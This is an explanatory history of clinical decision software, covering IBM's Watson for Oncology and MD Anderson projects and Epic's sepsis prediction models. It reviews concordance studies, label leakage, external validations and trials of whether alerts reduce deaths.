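IBM also worked with the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston on a different system, the Oncology Expert Advisor. MD Anderson announced it in October 2013 under the heading "MD Anderson Taps IBM Watson to Power 'Moon Shots' Mission", which Selanikio quotes in *The Shaming of Watson*. The system was to analyse the hospital's existing records of patients with leukaemia and lung cancer. Doctors would then use the results to advise on care and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017).

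Getting Watson to read medical records itself was technically harder than building Watson for Oncology, which could rely on a nurse or doctor to pick out the relevant facts. Lynda Chin, who led the record-reading project, told STAT that her team spent countless hours trying to get Watson to cope with the records' acronyms, shorthand, mistakes and individual writing styles. She said a shortage of data was the bigger obstacle. The system would have needed records from many hospitals to discover which groups of patients respond to which drugs, and there was no network to supply those records. She said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients was not a very big number.

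MD Anderson spent $62.1 million before it shelved the system. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that University of Texas auditors found the hospital had skirted procurement rules. Chin had arranged contracts with IBM and the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, which was to write a business plan for any resulting products. MacSurfer notes that most of the agreements were not competitively bid. The project also bypassed the hospital's normal approval process for information technology, and the auditors criticized MD Anderson for paying contractors' invoices too freely, according to Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson*.

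The project's goal also kept changing. The team worked first on one type of leukaemia, then on another, and then on lung cancer. It planned pilots at two other hospitals, but these never took place, according to a Forbes report that Best Practice AI quotes. Chin left MD Anderson in 2015. IBM withdrew in September 2016, according to the commentator Thomas Dinsmore. The project's end became public with the audit in February 2017, and IBM defended the system.

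Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, blames the leadership. Chin was an experienced medical researcher, but her résumé showed no background in artificial intelligence or in managing computer projects. He also suspects that the partner hospitals refused to upload confidential records to MD Anderson's system. The audit fits his view, but it examined purchasing, so it can't show whether the software would have worked under better management. Chin's account of the technical problems is first-hand, but she had an interest in blaming the difficulty of the task. Both are probably partly right. Either way, the MD Anderson failure is weak evidence about Watson for Oncology, which different people built in a different way.

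### Agreement with doctors in India, South Korea and China

Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured how often its recommendations matched local doctors' choices. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) found 26 such studies. Researchers usually counted a match if the doctors' choice appeared anywhere among Watson's green or orange options, so the table gives the figure for green options separately.

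| Hospital or country | Cancer | Patients | Matched a green option | Matched green or orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal, India, first comparison | Breast | 638 | 46% | 73% |
| Manipal, after a second look | Breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| Gachon, South Korea | Colon | 656 | 48.9% | 65.8% |
| Gachon, South Korea | Colon and rectal | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Gachon, South Korea | Advanced stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
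| Ruijin, Shanghai | Colon and rectal | 250 | 80.8% | 91% |
| China | Breast | 1,301 | 25.1% | 69.4% |
| China | Metastatic breast | 102 | 17.7% | 27.5% |

The 93% agreement from Manipal Hospitals in Bangalore became the best-known result, but it depends on an unusual second review. The hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists who discuss difficult cases, had treated the patients between 2014 and 2016. Because treatments might have changed since then, the researchers asked the board to reconsider its choices, but only in the cases in which Watson had disagreed. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, points out that this second review could raise the agreement but not lower it, and he would trust only the first comparison. In that comparison, the board's choice matched a green option in fewer than half of the cases.

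Coiera had other objections. The study left out several rare types of breast cancer because Watson had not been trained on them. Two oncology fellows read the records and entered the details by hand, so their skill may explain some of Watson's results, and nobody checked whether they would have coded the same patient alike. The paper also didn't report how many orange options Watson listed per patient, and a longer list is more likely to include the doctors' choice.

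IBM had publicized an earlier version of the result, with 90% agreement. Fierce Biotech's *IBM Watson agrees with cancer docs on treatment options* gives the breakdown as 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. Those two figures can't average to 90%, so they presumably come from the comparison before the second look. IBM also advertised Manipal's figures for lung (96%), rectal (93%) and colon cancer (81%) on its blog, with the message that Watson agreed with expert physicians in the vast majority of cases.

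Gachon University's Gil Medical Center was an enthusiastic customer, with a "Watson center" where patients sat with five doctors in front of Watson's screen. But in one study, its doctors' agreement with Watson on colon cancer was well below Manipal's. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019), a small study, reported much higher agreement at Gachon, 87%. The share of cases that matched a green option hardly differed between the two studies, so most of the gap came from the options Watson listed in orange.

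### Why the figures varied so much

Some of the disagreement stemmed from local drug approval and insurance coverage, and had little to do with the quality of anyone's judgement. In the Chinese study of metastatic breast cancer, 40.5% of the mismatches arose because Watson recommended CDK4/6 inhibitors, a class of drugs that China had not yet approved. In a Korean study, national insurance didn't cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

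Agreement could also fall sharply when a country's insurance rules changed. For metastatic patients in the large Gachon study, it fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after South Korean insurance began to pay for biologic drugs. Wu and colleagues explain that doctors switched to the new drugs while Watson kept ranking older chemotherapy first. Mark Kris, Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, had told STAT that the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer changed worldwide within a week of one conference presentation, but retraining Watson meant adding new literature and new cases.

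Watson's recommendations matched doctors' choices less often for older patients. In the Chinese study of 1,301 women, the odds of agreement on chemotherapy after surgery were about a third as high for women aged 70 or more as for younger women. In a Korean study of stomach cancer, the odds of agreement were less than a fifth as high for patients aged 80 or more. An older patient may be too frail for the standard treatment, or may not want it. In a case from Thailand, Watson recommended a chemotherapy combination for a 75-year-old with lung cancer that local specialists considered too toxic at that age, while the patient's own doctors had chosen a milder one.

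Other disagreements were about medicine itself. Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tried Watson on 31 test cases in 2017. About a third of the recommendations matched Danish practice, a third were somewhat similar and a third were completely different. The Danish doctors told Tupasela and Di Nucci that Watson relied on American studies they considered biased and would have discarded. The hospital did not buy the program.

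Local habits can't explain all of the disagreement. In a study of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients, agreement with Watson was 56%, and doctors attributed a third of the mismatches to advice that departed from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines. Those guidelines are American, and IBM said the program incorporated them.

### Why agreement isn't evidence of benefit

If Watson and a tumour board agree on 90 of 100 patients, following Watson's advice would change nothing for those 90, and the agreement rate doesn't show whose choice was better for the other ten. Even a program with 100% agreement could be useless to the doctors it agreed with. As with MYCIN, the program and the doctors may also both be wrong, and Tupasela and Di Nucci warn that high agreement then gives the hospital and the developer false confidence. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because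 Watson's recommendation could be wrong or could be better than the board's.

A few studies looked at survival. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, studied 235 stomach cancer patients in Qingdao. Those whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others. Two Chinese studies of colorectal cancer also found longer survival among patients whose treatment matched. This is the most favourable evidence on outcomes, but nobody assigned these patients to follow Watson's advice or ignore it. Doctors depart from standard treatment when a patient is frail, very ill or unable to pay, and such patients tend to die sooner whatever the treatment. Tian's team still found the association after adjusting for some differences between patients, but records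 rarely include everything a doctor notices.

The most careful test of the advice itself was done at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, with funding from IBM. Suwanvecho and colleagues paired Watson's green option with the treatment the patient had received, and asked a panel of the hospital's oncologists to judge the two without knowing which was which. The design resembles that of MYCIN's blinded evaluation in 1979, and Edward Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN, co-wrote the paper.

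In 166 of the 313 pairs, the two treatments were identical and the panel did not review them. In the remaining 147, the panel found the doctors' treatment acceptable in 100 (68%) and Watson's in 72 (49%). When both were acceptable but the panel preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the doctors' 14 times. The comparison favored the doctors, since "acceptable" meant in line with the hospital's own practice. But the researchers had excluded cases where Watson's treatments weren't available in Thailand, which helped Watson.

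There is less evidence on whether the program changed decisions. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a study in which a tumour board that used Watson for high-risk breast cancer changed its decision in 5% of cases, and adherence to guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. In an American study of 88 cases, breast cancer experts agreed with Watson 80.8% of the time whether or not they had seen its advice, while blood cancer specialists' agreement rose from 60.7% to 88.5% after they saw it. Non-experts clearly took the advice, but their agreement with Watson doesn't show whether the advice was good enough to follow.

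The hospital that relied on Watson most was UB Songdo, in Mongolia's capital. It had no cancer specialists, and its general doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. The manager of Bumrungrad's Watson programme, whose company owned most of UB Songdo, described this as an enormous benefit. It may have been, because the alternative was treatment by doctors with little or no cancer training. But nobody there was qualified to recognise bad advice, so Watson was in effect choosing the treatment, although it was sold as an adviser.

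### The slides of 2017 and IBM's reply

In July 2018 STAT published a second investigation, based on slides that Norden had presented inside IBM in June and July 2017, shortly before he left. IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" while the company was promoting the product worldwide, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. The slides described the advice as "often inaccurate" and raised doubts about the training and the underlying technology. They also included customer complaints, one from a doctor at Jupiter who dismissed the product in crude terms, as Healthcare Dive reports.

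Gizmodo describes one of the examples, a test case of a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that carries a warning about severe or fatal bleeding. The later Bangkok study contains a milder version of the same problem. Watson recommended a combination that included bevacizumab for a patient with advanced lung cancer, and the panel rejected it because of the bleeding risk and the cost.

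Fortune (2018) reported that no patients had been harmed. Oncologists who reviewed the advice would have caught a mistake like the one in the test case. But no study had followed patients in a way that would reveal harm, and a subtler error, such as recommending a somewhat inferior drug, would be very hard to notice in a single patient.

IBM called STAT's account neither accurate nor timely. It said that the recommendations drew on data from real patients and that Watson now covered 13 cancers and was in use at 230 hospitals, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). IBM also said Watson had "supported care" for more than 84,000 patients, a figure that Best Practice AI quotes. The objection about timing was fair, because the slides were a year old and the product had changed. But IBM's figures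 show only how widely Watson was used, which doesn't establish that its advice was good.

The slides are more damaging as evidence of what IBM knew. Norden presented them before STAT's first investigation, in which company executives said Watson was ensuring top-quality care. The executives also admitted to STAT that the product was in its infancy.

### Withdrawal and sale

IBM stopped offering Watson for Oncology around the end of 2020. Lohr reported that by July 2021 the company had settled on more modest aims for the Watson brand. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. Much of the business was software and data from companies IBM had bought, including Truven, which cost $2.6 billion in 2016 and gave IBM access to 100 million patient records.

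### Competing explanations

Many critics blamed the technology. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Strickland (2019), in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, that language software of the time missed ambiguities and subtle clues in medical text that a doctor would notice. This explains a good deal about MD Anderson, where Watson had to read records, but less about Watson for Oncology, where people entered the facts and doctors supplied the answers. Simpler programs did better on concordance. Wu and colleagues report agreement above 90% for OncoDoc2 in France and 99% for EasyOncology on prostate cancer in Germany. Both were decision trees that followed published guidelines step by step.

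The training is a more convincing explanation. A few specialists at one wealthy American hospital had taught the program their own preferences, partly using invented cases, and the results were worst where local practice differed most. Better training of the same kind, adapted to local practice, would have raised agreement but also removed most of the reason for a specialist to consult the program. When Bumrungrad adapted Watson to the Japanese guidelines its doctors used for stomach cancer, the doctors saw little point in it because they already knew the treatments they had just added.

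The task also lacked settled answers. Cancer specialists often disagree, especially about what to do after the first treatment has failed, and the doctors who trained Watson on bladder cancer openly acknowledged how little evidence they had. To outperform the doctors who trained it, Watson would have had to learn from patient outcomes. Chin hoped for this in Houston, and IBM stated it as a long-term goal, but nobody had the data. Watson could therefore offer experts little at best, though it might still have helped general doctors in places like Mongolia.

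None of these problems forced IBM to sell the program when it did. The company was under commercial pressure. By 2017 its revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row, and it valued the health care market at $200 billion. Users did find real advantages in Watson. Doctors at Gachon liked having survival figures on the screen when a junior doctor disagreed with a senior one, and the lead oncologist at Manipal said that for every case his tumour board discussed, there were five it had no time for. IBM could have offered Watson for those purposes, as Sloan Kettering's opinion with a reading list, while it tested whether the advice suited other countries. Such a test could have been small, since Rigshospitalet needed only 31 cases to find out.

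## The Epic Sepsis Model and its successors, 2017 to 2026

IBM had to persuade each hospital to buy Watson for Oncology. Epic Systems could reach hospitals more easily because it already supplied many of them in the United States with their electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores patient data and lets clinicians order care. By 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic built a sepsis warning into the EHR. Like mammography software, the warning ran on data the hospital already had, so nobody had to type in a case.

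### Why sepsis is hard to define

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment improves survival, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague, and a doctor who sees a patient with an infection often can't tell whether that patient will need a prescription or intensive care. This makes software that checks every patient several times an hour attractive. Hospitals also have another reason to want it, because federal agencies judge them on sepsis.

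No laboratory test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases from combinations of events in the patient's record, using several definitions. Dutta and colleagues applied three of these definitions to the same 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system.

| Definition | Main use | Cases found | Median time from arrival to onset |
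|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 1.7 hours |

The largest count is about two and a half times the smallest, so a model's measured accuracy depends heavily on the definition its testers choose. Some definitions also depend on what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3, as researchers usually compute it, a patient counts as a case only if someone ordered a culture (a test for microbes in blood or another fluid) and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated doesn't count, although an early warning ought to help that patient most.

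### How Epic's model worked

Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It used penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + ...

Here *p* is the estimated probability of sepsis, each *x* is an input such as the patient's age or heart rate, and each *b* is a weight fitted to data from past patients. The penalty keeps a weight small unless the data strongly support a larger one, which makes the model less likely to fit quirks of its training data. Epic's inputs covered age and other personal details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures.

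The model produced a score from 0 to 100, which the software recalculated every 15 or 20 minutes in most of the hospitals that later studied it. A score of 6 was supposed to mean a 6% chance of sepsis. Each hospital chose the score that would set off an alert, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model in its documentation. By the summer of 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

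At least one test of the model had been published by then. The University of Colorado's hospitals licensed the model in 2017, and Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) tested it on 8,206 stays at five of them in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*. One member of the team worked for Epic. The model had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the warning score the hospitals already used. At a threshold of 5, it found 66% of the sepsis cases, and 44% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

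That positive predictive value looks good partly because sepsis was common in the sample. Bennett and colleagues used billing codes to identify cases, and by that measure 18% of stays involved sepsis. In a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right about only about 20% of the patients it flagged.

More seriously, the test showed that patients' scores reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for a first lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis. Staff had therefore probably suspected sepsis for hours before a typical alert. Bennett and colleagues reported the delay and suggested that it arose partly because the model did not yet run in the emergency departments. But they gave the delay one sentence in a two-page paper, and still described the model as moderately accurate and better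 than the existing system.

### The Michigan test, 2021

The first validation of the model that its researchers described as independent appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at their hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Singh chaired the committee that oversaw machine learning there. The hospital had a licence for the model, and according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic’s sepsis prediction model*, nobody had independently checked how well it worked.

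Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the results were as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| All stays | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model found about 840 cases of sepsis, missed about 1,700 and raised about 6,100 false alarms. Its sensitivity was 33%, its specificity 83% and its positive predictive value 12%. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the range in Epic's documentation, and it was poorly calibrated.

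A clinician who checked each patient only once, at the first alert, would have had to check eight patients to find one who developed sepsis at some point during the stay. A clinician who checked again at every score above the threshold, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case.

The 843 cases also overstate how much the model could help, because doctors were already treating most of those patients. Wong and colleagues counted antibiotics as timely if patients received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterward. The model flagged 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, 7% of all the cases. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed. These figures imply that roughly 870 patients got antibiotics late or not at all, and that the model flagged about a fifth of them. Staff would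 have had to respond to 38 flagged stays for each of the 183 patients.

The model could have helped at most 183 patients, and probably fewer, because that count assumes that doctors would have acted on every alert and that every patient would have benefited.

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model in routine care before anyone outside Epic and its partners had published a test of this size. That was overdeployment, and the hospitals share the blame with Epic. They had the scores and patient records needed to validate the model locally, which were all Michigan needed for its study.

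### Why Epic's figures were higher

Singh gave the University of Michigan two explanations for the gap. First, Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. Second, it had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would notice sepsis, and Singh pointed out that they sometimes miss it. He objected that Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

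The model's use of antibiotics as a predictor added to the problem. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders a blood culture and an antibiotic. At twenty past two the software recalculates the score with the antibiotic included, and the score crosses the alert threshold. At five o'clock the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who compares the alert with the formal onset will credit the model with a warning of more than two and a half hours, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert.

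This is called label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the answer. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues measured its effect on Epic's model. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and varied the cutoff after which they ignored the model's predictions. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors had recognised the problem.

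| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row is above Epic's advertised range and the second is close to the 2021 result, so much of the dispute was about which predictions to count. In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as among all patients, so staff could have done about as well by picking patients at random. That row describes the usual situation, because in 85% of sepsis cases an order came before the patient met the definition.

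The AUC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the team counted only predictions made before the blood culture order. It was 0.61 for predictions made before any order for fluids. Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher, suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’*, 2024).

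Leakage explains only part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, personal details and past visits, with no information about orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The record contains less information early in a stay, and patients who will later develop sepsis may not yet look different from anyone else. The AUC of Epic's model fell further (by 0.15, against 0.09), which is a sign of leakage, but part of the problem is that sepsis is very hard to predict before a competent doctor suspects it.

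The study also can't identify the patients whom doctors would have missed without help. An order for a lactate test is a rough sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, since doctors also order the test for other reasons.

### Differences between hospitals and over time

A team from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University compared the Epic Sepsis Model's performance at nine hospitals, using over 800,000 patient encounters. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. This is unfortunate because these hospitals have the most to gain from a good warning.

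One likely reason is that very ill patients are hard to tell apart. When Dutta and colleagues tested the later version of the model within a single health system, its AUC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings, but an emergency department treats people with minor injuries as well as people with failing organs, so a model can get a high AUC there by ranking the obviously healthy below the obviously sick.

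A model's accuracy can also decline over time at the same hospital. The health news site STAT and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology investigated this form of dataset shift and published their methods in *AI Gone Astray* (2022). They used MIMIC-IV, a public set of hospital records, to train models that imitated the approaches of Epic and another vendor, Dascena, then tracked how well the models predicted sepsis in later patients. Some got worse. The steepest decline was in a neural network built on Epic's inputs, whose AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade.

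This is good evidence that a sepsis model can lose accuracy over time, and that a hospital which tests a model only at installation may not notice. It is weaker evidence about Epic's product, because the network was a replica and a different kind of model from Epic's logistic regression, which may have lost accuracy faster or slower. In *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms*, written for the Mayo Clinic's technology arm, Halamka and Cerrato (2022) concluded from the investigation that clinicians and computer staff should work together to reconcile a model's predictions with clinical common sense.

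### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study in a statement to Jercich, reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said that Wong and colleagues had analysed a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals do before real use. According to Epic, they had also picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one to reduce false alarms.

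A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more cases, when the model was already missing two thirds of them. Changing the threshold would not have changed the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Michigan's operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6 from within Epic's recommended range.

Epic also pointed out that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have gone unnoticed. This was its best argument, because it measured the benefit in patients whom doctors had not treated promptly. Some hospitals might accept 38 alerts to reach one such patient, especially if a nurse could dismiss most of them in a minute. But Epic had not sold the model on that basis, and a hospital could not have calculated that ratio from an AUC.

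Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. Customers could read the model's documentation, but that does little to help an outside researcher who wants to check the product before a hospital buys it.

Later research suggests that some of Epic's other models had similar problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of several of Epic's predictive models, including ones for deterioration and readmission. AUCs were lower than Epic had reported and varied widely. The review covered 22 studies with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, according to TechTarget.

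### The rebuilt model

Epic replaced the model in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it had begun work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and had released it in August 2022. Dutta and colleagues date the release to November.

The changes addressed several of the criticisms. Epic replaced its own definition of sepsis with the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3. It began recommending that each hospital train the model on data from its own patients before using it, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. It also replaced logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by those before it. This lets the model learn how signs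 combine, for example that a fast pulse matters more in a patient with low blood pressure.

Andrew Wong and researchers at several institutions tested the new version at four health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis. For each system, the team calculated the score at which the model would catch 60% of cases.

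| Health system | Score needed | AUC | AUC before doctors' first orders | Positive predictive value | Median warning before those orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 3.2 hours |
| Emory, Atlanta | 37 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science | 29 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 7.1 hours |

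The old model, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values from 7% to 14%. The new model was better at every site and every threshold. Its AUC barely changed when the team counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, a check on which the old model had done badly.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get several times too many alerts, or too few. The model also performed worse at the two sites that treat the most complex patients.

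False alarms remained common. Staff would have to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the total but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate. The results exclude patients who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

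The study's design could have made the model look more accurate than it was, because doctors were seeing its alerts. A patient counted as a case only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to do both could help create the case it had predicted. The rate of sepsis didn't rise after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model at Mass General Brigham for five and a half months in 2024 and storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, the definition used to train it, 0.94 for SEP-1 and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event. Accuracy held up when the team counted only predictions made before orders for antibiotics and blood cultures, but for Sepsis-3 the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate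 order.

At a threshold of 9, the model identified 82% of the Sepsis-3 cases, a median of 3.4 hours before onset, and flagged 21% of all visits. Only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis, which meant about 37,000 false alarms, or roughly 25 a day at each of the nine hospitals. Raising the threshold never brought the positive predictive value above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

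The overall AUC was also high partly because many cases were easy. Two thirds of the visits were to emergency departments and ended without admission, and almost none of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

The results of a third test depended heavily on how researchers counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint from Tufts, found an AUC of 0.86 for the rebuilt model per patient but only 0.62 per prediction. The per-patient figure uses the highest score in each stay, so it shows whether patients with sepsis scored high at some point. The per-prediction figure treats each score separately, which is closer to what a nurse faces when deciding whether a particular alert matters.

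In August 2025 Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the original model and 95, with 731 hospitals, using the new version. Some of those that kept the original may have tested it and found it good enough for their patients. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied two Texas emergency departments where the original was still producing alerts throughout 2023, at Epic's recommended threshold of 6.

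### Whether warnings reduce deaths

A better AUC saves lives only if the alert reaches someone who can act, that person treats the patient sooner than they otherwise would, and the earlier treatment helps. Several groups have studied whether alerts improve patient outcomes, using Epic's original model and software from other developers.

| Software and place | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's original model, Prisma Health, South Carolina | Before and after alerts, 11,512 encounters | Odds of death in hospital from sepsis 44% lower |
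| Epic's original model, MetroHealth | Randomised, 598 emergency patients | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 |
| TREWS, Johns Hopkins | Prompt or late response to alerts, 6,877 patients | Deaths 3.3 percentage points lower |
| COMPOSER, University of California San Diego | Before and after alerts, 6,217 patients | Deaths 1.9 percentage points lower |

Epic cited the Prisma result in its defence. The hospital first ran the model in the background, then switched on alerts for scores of 5 or more. With sepsis identified from billing codes, the model had an AUC of 0.83 and caught 86% of cases. Dutta and colleagues consider the study highly vulnerable to bias. When a hospital starts a campaign against sepsis, its doctors look harder for it and record milder cases, so the death rate among recorded cases falls even if treatment does not improve.

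TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), developed by Suchi Saria's group at Johns Hopkins, had the most impressive results of the period. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* describes treatment starting nearly two hours sooner. The study does not support so strong a headline. The researchers looked at sepsis patients at five hospitals whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. All of these patients were in hospitals that used TREWS, so the study shows that patients did better when clinicians responded quickly, after adjustment for how ill they were. Clinicians may respond fastest when the diagnosis is clear or the ward is quiet, and either could improve survival without the software.

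COMPOSER is a deep learning model designed to withhold a prediction when a patient differs too much from those it was trained on, which should spare staff some false alarms. The San Diego team compared deaths in two emergency departments before and after it went live, adjusting for trends over time. This is better than a simple before-and-after count, but the study had no comparison group without the software.

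The MetroHealth trial has the strongest design of the four because it randomly assigned which patients' doctors saw the alert. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following month. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, reports no rise in harmful treatment such as excess antibiotics or fluids. The same model that failed the Michigan test therefore seems to have helped in Cleveland. The two findings are compatible because MetroHealth used the model in the emergency department, where sepsis is easier to predict, and sent the alert to a pharmacist as well as the doctor, so someone was ready to prepare the antibiotic. With a good routine for responding to alerts, a modest model may help patients more than an accurate one whose alerts go unanswered. But the trial was small and took place in one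 hospital, and Kamran and colleagues cite another study of Epic's model that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

A much larger randomised trial supports the same conclusion. The trial, published in *JAMA* in late 2024, introduced an electronic alert in random order on 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, with about 60,000 patients. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. The alert used no machine learning and went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: low blood pressure, fast breathing and confusion. The wards had no electronic screening before, so the trial doesn't show that a simple rule beats Epic's model or TREWS. Its result still means that developers of complicated models should have to show that their models do better than a simple one.

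Other products have reached the market on evidence of accuracy. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA authorised in April 2024, combines blood markers with data from the record to estimate the risk of sepsis in patients whose doctors already suspect an infection. Leakage is less of a concern here because the product isn't meant to identify patients before their doctors do. Its developers reported an AUC of 0.81 in patients from other hospitals. *An artificial intelligence (AI) tool achieved high diagnostic accuracy for the identification* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Bhargava and colleagues of an AI tool for the same kind of patient, which also found high accuracy in identifying sepsis and predicting how patients would fare. Predicting which patients are likely to die helps doctors decide who needs intensive care, but accurate predictions don't show that using the tool reduces deaths.

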